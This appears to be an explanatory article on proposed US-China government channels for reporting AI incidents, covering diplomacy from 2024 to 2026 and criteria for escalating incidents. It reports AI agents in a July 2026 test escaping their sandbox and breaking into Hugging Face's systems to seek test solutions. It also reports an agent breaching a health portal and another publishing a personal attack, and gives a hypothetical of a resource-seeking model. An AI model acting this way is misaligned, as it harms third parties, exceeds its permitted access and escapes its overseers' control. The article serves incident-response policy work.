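# Channels between states for reporting AI incidents

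## What an AI incident channel between states is, and why governments want one

An AI incident channel is an agreed route, with named contacts and procedures, by which one government tells another that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The idea comes from Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly diplomatic telegrams moved, the two countries agreed on a direct line between their leaders, and a 1971 agreement dealt with accidents involving nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed both agreements as templates for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI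 safety talks*. What counts as an incident and who will answer the line have not been settled.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of the current discussion goes back to a case in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One of the models was an internal research prototype. Both ran as agents, meaning programs that carry out long series of actions without a person directing each one, in a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

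Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement, and told the public on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, and the company did not know which model had powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had leaked.

OpenAI's later technical report gives the rest of the sequence. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to a test run, but staff did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own clean-up, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.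 It became clear only then that the two companies were probably looking at the same event.

OpenAI (2026) announced its models' part in the break-in on 21 July. It had briefed the Trump administration beforehand, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two days after the announcement, a White House official confirmed that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, knew of the matter, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that nobody knew whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

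Suppose the agents had ended up in the servers of a hospital in Shanghai or a ministry in Beijing. In the real incident, a week passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery of its source. During that week, Chinese investigators would have had evidence of a skilled and very fast intruder, and perhaps the name of a server belonging to an American company. The US government would have known nothing, because OpenAI did not yet know. If the Chinese government had asked, an American official could have denied any involvement in good faith and been wrong. The two companies identified the source by comparing credentials, and it is hard to picture a Chinese ministry and an American laboratory doing the same within a day. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

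The comparison needs care because the agents went to Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold the solutions to their test, which a hospital would not have had. But they also used accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them as a relay or to store data, so the incident did involve organisations with no connection to the test. OpenAI told the owners of those services directly. VOA reported that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent has since breached a government health data portal.

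### Notification, information sharing, consultation and testing

An AI incident, as the term is used here, is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes serious harm or comes close to it. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, use a stricter definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a provisional design published after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. They require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, and they exclude slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in meets their definition.

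Proposals often bundle together several kinds of communication between governments about AI incidents, which are easier to understand separately. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, for example, Godek and Elmgren propose a single standing dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

A *notification* is a prompt factual warning about one incident, sent while the other side can still act on it. Elmgren and Koh chose the word over "reporting" because reporting suggests a duty to a regulator. Slides for a May workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, use "incident reporting" in that sense, to mean a formal submission made within a set period after the event, typically one-way, from industry to an authority.

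*Information sharing* is the routine exchange of lessons, risks and practices when there is no emergency. *Consultation* is the discussion after a notification in which the governments clear up doubts and agree on what to change. A *testing exchange* is the sharing of methods, results or access for evaluating AI models, either between governments or between developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes that the United States and China begin with testing for extreme risks, which it compares to crash tests for cars. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab has already built its own evaluations, and that a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic found their results similar to his company's.

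| | Speed | Who takes part | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Hours, or minutes in the worst case | Duty officers and technical staff; leaders if the danger is grave | It admits a failure and may expose a weakness that is still open |
| Information sharing | Continuous, or on a fixed calendar | Officials, companies, researchers | Least of the four, if the incidents are old and the details general |
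| Consultation | Days to months after the event | Diplomats and technical experts, perhaps the developer | It raises the matter of blame and invites requests for more detail |
| Testing exchange | Planned weeks or months ahead | Testing institutes and developers | Methods give away little; results and access show what a model can do |

The speeds in the table are rough orders of magnitude, since no state has run such a channel long enough for anyone to measure them. The differences still matter for design, because a duty officer who urgently has to warn a foreign counterpart cannot wait for the clearances that an exchange of test results would need. Routine sharing can also support notification. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges on the same line so that it stays in working order.

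### The five steps of a warning

A warning is useful only if five steps succeed: the developer detects the incident, it reports this to its own government, that government decides to notify the other government, someone transmits the message, and the other government receives it, understands it and responds.

Detection was the slow step in July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The victim noticed the attack before the developer did, which suggests that a channel should let states ask whether an attack came from the other side, as well as send warnings. But a question alone might not have helped much. OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure on 17 July and looked into possible harm to its own data. Three days later, a comparison of particular credentials and a server name settled the matter. A government that asks a rival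 for help would therefore have to hand over technical evidence from inside its own compromised network, and it may well hesitate to do so.

The weakest formal step is the report from company to government. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 article in Spanish, Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. They add that leading companies in both countries do not currently supply the information a channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large developers to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

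Elmgren and Koh disagree that domestic reporting must come first. They accept that poor visibility at home could cause confusion between the two states, but they think that waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long and that a voluntary channel requires little to set up. There is a good case for building the channel early, since contacts and message formats take time to negotiate and do no harm while unused. But the case for relying on information sent through it is poor until companies have to report incidents, because a government could give a false assurance without knowing it. In the Shanghai hospital example, a channel without domestic reporting behind it would have carried a confident and false "not ours", and Beijing might have taken the error for a lie once the truth came out.

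Once officials know of an incident, they must judge whether it is serious enough to report and whether it crosses a border. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) offers tests for deciding which incidents to escalate, which merit an alert and which to discard. Sending the warning can also be difficult. The Defense Telephone Link, an existing line between the American and Chinese militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, who also doubt that the people on existing lines have the expertise to assess an AI incident. For the warning to help, the receiving state must then act on it, for example by cutting off an affected system, changing passwords or holding back a retaliation.

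### Two dangers

Governments hope that a channel will help with two dangers, and the July case shows how differently they behave.

Governments want a channel partly for incidents in which harm spreads before the other side can act. Elmgren and Koh give two examples. In one, a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once. In the other, thieves steal the weights of an advanced model (the numerical parameters that let anyone with enough computers run it) and let them circulate. Ruhl imagines China learning that a laboratory in a third country has trained a model that is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into infrastructure systems. In that scenario, Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to work together. In such cases, the receiving state needs technical detail, delivered to the people who run networks.

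Any exchange between governments may be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The intruder moved through several internal clusters over a single weekend, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face with its findings, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity. When an incident moves this fast, a notification will probably come too late for the first victim, but it can help the next one, or other organisations that the same agents have reached without anybody noticing.

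The other danger is that a state mistakes an accident for an attack. In that case, a message can still be very useful even if it arrives after the damage. In Ruhl's military scenario, an American autonomous vehicle loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that nobody ordered whatever the vehicle is doing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a civilian example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In such cases the receiver needs a reason to believe the sender, and the message sometimes needs to reach someone very senior. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that if an incident involved nuclear command systems, communication should reach the leaders of both countries quickly.

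Some evidence suggests that this sort of reassurance works between the United States and China. In 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly used the military line to tell his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl, who cites the episode, acknowledges that it proves little, since most crisis messages are classified and we can't know what would have happened without the call.

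The two dangers also call for reports at different times. A government trying to stop harm from spreading should send what it has right away, even if half of it turns out to be wrong. But if it is trying to persuade a suspicious rival that an event was an accident, it would rather wait until it is sure, because a correction the next day looks like a change of story.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

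Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel Elmgren and Koh propose would cover malfunctions, loss of control and unintended effects across borders, but also two kinds of deliberate act, misuse by non-state actors and theft by third parties. It would exclude clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to a state, which they leave to other mechanisms.

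For practical reasons, Elmgren and Koh rule out attribution and intelligence exchange, and limit the channel to technical facts about incidents that both governments have an interest in containing. A government that has launched an attack will not notify its target, and a government that believes it has been attacked will want to accuse rather than warn. If the channel carried accusations, it would soon carry little else. The US and China have plenty to argue about. On 8 September 2026, for example, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, and China called the charge groundless, as The Straits Times reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

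The distinction between accidents and attacks depends on a fact that the victim usually lacks. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not have said whether it faced a criminal, a state or somebody's runaway test. The state sending a notification may know, since it can check its own developers' records, so excluding attacks makes sense as a rule about what to send. It works badly as a rule about what to ask, because a ministry that may use the channel only for accidents will not use it when it suspects an attack, even though asking might show that the suspicion was wrong. A sensible reading would let either state ask about any serious AI-driven event of unknown origin, and would move the matter elsewhere once one formally blames the other. A state could still pass off a real attack as an accident, and a channel offers no protection against that.

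In general, a channel can do much less than the word "hotline" may suggest. It doesn't limit what either country develops, so a government could report an incident and approve a larger training run the same day. Elmgren and Koh describe their channel as voluntary and confined to communication, with no enforceable commitments. That makes it a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their capabilities. The Straits Times quotes Chan's view that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A channel also doesn't verify what a government reports. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which spent the following weeks checking its account against its records. A foreign government notified on the first day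 would have had only the sender's word.

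## The United States–China channel, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026. For most of the time in between, the two governments had no official dialogue on AI. When they announced the channel, each side gave it one sentence in a list of summit results. The rest of what is known comes from ministry statements, a speech and remarks to reporters.

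### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Geneva talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met on 14 May 2024. *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024), a commentary in the state-run China Daily, called the talks an "in-depth, professional and constructive exchange of views". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the outcomes modest.

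The talks struggled partly because the two sides sent different kinds of officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. This contrast may be a little overstated, since Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the Chinese science and industry ministries and the internet regulator among the agencies that took part in support. Geopolitechs gives more weight to the two sides' different aims. China saw the dialogue as one part of building a steadier relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the American side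 wanted a specialised discussion of AI safety and national security.

That difference probably explains more than a shortage of engineers does. Officials who see a meeting as part of the whole relationship will raise other issues in that relationship, whatever their training. This is a nuisance in a dialogue, but it could be worse in an incident channel, because an officer who sends a technical warning needs a counterpart who will treat it as a technical warning.

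In November 2024, Biden and Xi declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each side had its own reasons for the policy. Such a declaration is relatively easy to make because it needs no duty officers, message formats or deadlines.

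Official talks on AI then lapsed. In early September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found the gap of more than two years remarkable, given the pace of development and the growing number of incidents. She argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

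### From Beijing to Manhattan

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The company withheld the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to strengthen their systems. The group later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. China therefore had reason to worry about a model that its institutions could not examine.

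Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Neither statement was about the two countries warning each other of incidents.

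The talks took four months to arrange. On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the first official discussions devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office, but the talks also covered trade. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan on 20 September, in a building that JPMorgan had lent them.

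There, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He called it a "notification mechanism", according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). He presented it to reporters as a means of communication without the formal structures of a treaty, and said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the issue that Stanciuc notes Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Li described the talks as "not bad". The Chinese readout listed AI among the subjects but contained no response to the American proposal.

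On 24 September a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later the ministry said that He and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, would set up the AI dialogue under the same consultation mechanism, and that a first session had already taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. By the ministry's account, the dialogue has therefore met at least once, during a round of trade talks and before the presidents had announced it.

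### The two texts of September

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late on the 25th, and China published its own list of eight "deliverables and understandings" the next day. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the English version of *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency.

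| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Standing of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Scope | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
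| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Duty to report | None stated | None stated |

The obvious difference is the name used for AI. Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call it "super intelligence" in official communications, and he wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like the term. The White House went further and presented the term as agreed between the leaders. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of the conversation.

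Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human abilities. Under that definition, a channel for superintelligence incidents would cover none of the events that led governments to want one, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the difference is probably only in vocabulary. But whoever drafts the rule for what triggers a report will have to choose a term and define it, and China has so far committed only to respecting the American term.

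The published commitment is weaker than the proposal. On 20 September Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of incidents that amount to national security events. Five days later, the texts referred to a communication channel, without mentioning notification or that threshold. A notification mechanism implies that a government must send a message once a condition is met, but governments can leave a communication channel unused without breaking a promise. The change may mean little, since summit statements are compressed and Bessent was still describing the channel in November as a way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

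The Chinese list also has a separate paragraph on the two militaries, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The AI channel would presumably handle a runaway civilian agent, and the military channel a collision between warships. Either channel could handle an autonomous military vehicle that has lost contact with its operators, and neither government's text assigns such a case.

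Trump and Xi spoke about AI differently around the summit. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump announced beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, whereas Xi said at the White House that the development of AI should always remain under human control. On 29 September Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题* reported that remark alongside the agreement made a few days earlier. The remark is compatible with the agreement, since an incident channel doesn't restrict anyone's products, but it suggests that the American side would accept little else. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*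 (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it.

### Shenzhen

*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, posted on social media on 2 October, gave the fullest public agenda for the November talks. It appeared on Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by China's state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November.

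The post proposes that the two sides first agree on a classification of risks, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen when a side fails to report. The post argues that the arrangement cannot remain verbal, because without notifications there would be no stock of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It also calls for placing AI in a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

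Zaobao credits this agenda to the Chinese negotiators, but the original post attributes to them only the plan to discuss specifics, so the list is better read as a strong hint than as China's official position. Bessent had proposed a line of communication, and the post goes further by calling for deadlines and consequences. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reported in early October that the American side had not yet published its own agenda.

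In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, which the September texts had not mentioned. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

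Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and three days after Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026). Bessent gave the American account on television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

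If both governments hold to this, it goes well beyond the November 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. How far beyond is hard to say, because Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" actions in the same interview. Those are very different rules for an army that uses AI to sort radar images or schedule supplies. The Global Times account includes Xi's general call for human control but no agreement about military decisions. Neither that account nor the Reuters report mentions the incident channel, which Bessent had brought up only ten days earlier.

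The next session of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from UDN, the two sides had set the session for 27 November, and their teams were still working out the agenda and participants through the trade consultation mechanism. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from the Chinese business news group Caixin, still described the session as due that month.

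It is unclear whether the session took place or whether the channel is operating. The White House fact sheet, the Chinese list of outcomes, the Commerce Ministry's statement and Bessent's speech all describe a channel that the two governments have agreed to create. None announces a working line or names an office that would answer it.

### What the governments have left open

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's national security threshold is the only one an official has proposed, and it could exclude many incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.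 An agent that broke into a Chinese university's server would meet Triolo's condition but might well fall below Bessent's threshold.

The governments have not named any staff either. Vice Premier He and Treasury Secretary Bessent head the dialogue, but they will not be examining server logs themselves when an incident occurs. Triolo expects that the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through. Without those abilities, it argues, the endorsement of leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The paper was writing about the talks promised in May, but its argument also fits the September result fairly well.

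No text contains a deadline, and the effect of one would depend heavily on when it began to run. In the July case, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test a week after it ended, and went public the next day. A 24-hour limit counted from the intrusion would have expired before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. If the limit ran from discovery, OpenAI could have met it by reporting on the day of the public announcement, when a foreign government could already read the news.

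The texts also leave open what happens after an alert. They do not require the receiving government to acknowledge a message, and they give it no right to ask for evidence. Nor do they stop it from publishing what it has learned or using the information to argue for sanctions. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Until they agree on that, an official deciding whether to send a warning has to guess what the other government will do with it.

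### The dispute over what the talks should seek

These gaps are partly due to haste, but American specialists also disagree about the purpose of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has the most ambitious aim. In passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he wants safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". This aim is appealing because limits on development might reduce the number of incidents, which a warning system would not do.

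MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this treats risk reduction as if it were arms control, with each side trading concessions. They would rather have technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and contain risks. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each country adopts a safeguard because it judges it useful, whether or not the other follows. The nuclear statement of 2024 is their model. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models could come later, once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

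Parallel action has a practical advantage, because it leaves no agreement for either government to withdraw from when relations sour. It works well for comparing testing methods but less well for an incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for a possible commitment to make contact outside the scheduled meetings when something urgent happens, yet they also say that the parties should not aim even at shared norms. A threshold for notification is a shared norm, though a modest one. The United States can decide by itself to test its models more strictly, but it has to negotiate with China over what China will report and by when.

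McGuire seems to expect much less than he would like. After the September summit, he said its limited results might already be near the most the relationship would allow, because China is still close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept limits. McGuire still saw value in dialogue to help the two governments understand the risks and build confidence in each other.

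Triolo's proposal lies between the two. He also rules out arms control, but he suggests a "crisis management mechanism" through which the governments would "define red lines" on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, stolen models and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this more than the next phase could reasonably deliver. Their objection is stronger against the red lines, which would limit what each state's own hackers and armed forces may do, than against the crisis mechanism. In September, two months after MacCarthy and Schonander wrote, the governments agreed to a minimal version of such a mechanism.

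McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander at least agree that chip controls should stay out of the talks. Domino Theory reported that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening those controls in exchange for a safety pact. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a topic that was also missing from the announced agenda in Shenzhen. Discussing those requirements would bring the governments closer to McGuire's constraints through domestic rules.

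Some former American officials value the talks more for what they reveal about China than for any agreement they might produce. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. This is probably the easiest argument to make to sceptics in Washington, since it requires neither trust nor concessions.

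Chu's argument is also awkward to make in public if the talks are meant to produce an incident channel, because she spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. To notify another government usefully, a government has to say that a system has failed, and often how. A Chinese official who had read Chu's remarks would have good reason to leave out how the system failed.

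## Deciding which incidents to report

The United States and China still have to agree on a trigger, the condition that calls for a notification. A duty officer must be able to apply it within hours, knowing only part of what has happened.

### What goes into a trigger

The simplest trigger for a report is a list of event types, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer losing the ability to shut down an agent. An officer can apply a list quickly, but it will not include incidents that nobody has imagined yet.

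A severity threshold covers unforeseen cases, but proposed thresholds differ widely. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short outline, would have governments report economic losses above $200,000. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to Francesca Gomez and colleagues' April 2026 study, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the minimum for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the most severe tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. Of the three, only the outline proposes its figure as a rule for warning another government. Still, SB 53's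 damage threshold is 5,000 times the outline's, so two governments could agree to report "serious incidents" and have very different events in mind.

Whether an incident crosses borders matters because a foreign government can do little about one confined to the country where it happened. But an incident can cross borders without being urgent. For example, a flawed model may harm people in thirty countries over two years, and a warning today would be worth about as much as one next month.

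The hardest choice is whether to report only events that have caused harm or also those that could. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, calls an event that leads to harm an AI incident and one that could plausibly lead to harm an AI hazard. A channel that covers only incidents will carry few reports and be easy to run, but many of its warnings will come too late to prevent harm.

### Missed incidents and false alarms

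A looser reporting trigger leads to fewer missed incidents but more false alarms. As an illustration, suppose officials learn of 1,000 AI-related events in a year, five of which deserve a warning to another government. Under a loose trigger, officials report all five and a tenth of the rest, so the other government receives about 105 warnings, of which one in 21 is worth acting on. Under a strict trigger that waits for confirmed harm, officials might report two of the five and a hundredth of the rest. The other government then receives about 12 warnings, of which one in six is worth acting on, but three dangerous incidents go unreported.

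Whether a government should warn others about an incident depends on how much harm a missed warning or a false alarm would do. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is dangerous, *B* the harm that an early warning would avert if it is, and *C* the harm that a false alarm would do. A warning is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 99 times *C*, the government should send a warning whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent.

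This favours loose triggers for the gravest incidents, but *C* isn't constant. An officer who has read fifty false alarms will read the next one less carefully, and a state that warns a rival also admits a failure. Gomez and colleagues write that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process, while delay can let avoidable harm spread. They propose two kinds of message: an escalation, which mobilises an international response, and an alert, which only passes on information or offers support.

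### Eight criteria for escalation

To build their rule, Gomez and colleagues reviewed SB 53, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, and incident rules from fields such as health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation. They began with 27 possible criteria and kept the eight that affect the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and can be assessed with the information available early. An assessor works through these eight in order.

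| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was an AI system part of the causal chain? | A confident no ends the assessment; an uncertain answer keeps the case open |
| 2. Scope | Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as defence? | The authors propose no exclusions |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can intervene or shut the system down? | Any yes: escalate |
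| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? | If so, assess them as a group |
| 5. Severity | Has harm of any one kind reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has the incident harmed two or more countries, or is it still spreading across a border? | Escalate if harm abroad is confirmed, if containment needs foreign action, or if the spreading harm is irreversible; otherwise alert |
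| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Would an averted incident have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure occur in other systems? | Yes to both: alert; otherwise no action |

Using the severity scale from researchers at MIT, an assessor rates each of ten kinds of harm from negligible to catastrophic, including physical injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democratic norms. In the pattern step, the assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model or dataset. The assessor looks back about 60 days for similar uses or users and about 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because these links take longer to notice.

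Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their reporting criteria. Officials can rarely establish intent early, and the international health rules apply to natural and deliberate outbreaks alike. An officer therefore doesn't have to decide whether an incident was an accident or an attack before sending a warning. This would have helped in July, when nobody knew who had broken into Hugging Face. But leaving intent out also means the criteria cover incidents that rival governments would find very hard to discuss.

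### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, and varied the facts of most to see when the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation:

- a Chinese-linked state group's use of Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries;
- sexualised deepfakes, some of them of children, which users of xAI's Grok produced at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour;
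- psychological harm among chatbot users, on the strength of OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors such as mania or suicidal thoughts;
- a campaign of AI-generated fake news that Russian military intelligence funded;
- a related Russian effort to plant propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data.

Two more incidents produced alerts. In the first, security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, that would have let them take over agent accounts, including some with permission to make payments. The company secured the database within hours. If thieves had used the access to move money, the result would have been escalation. In the second, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

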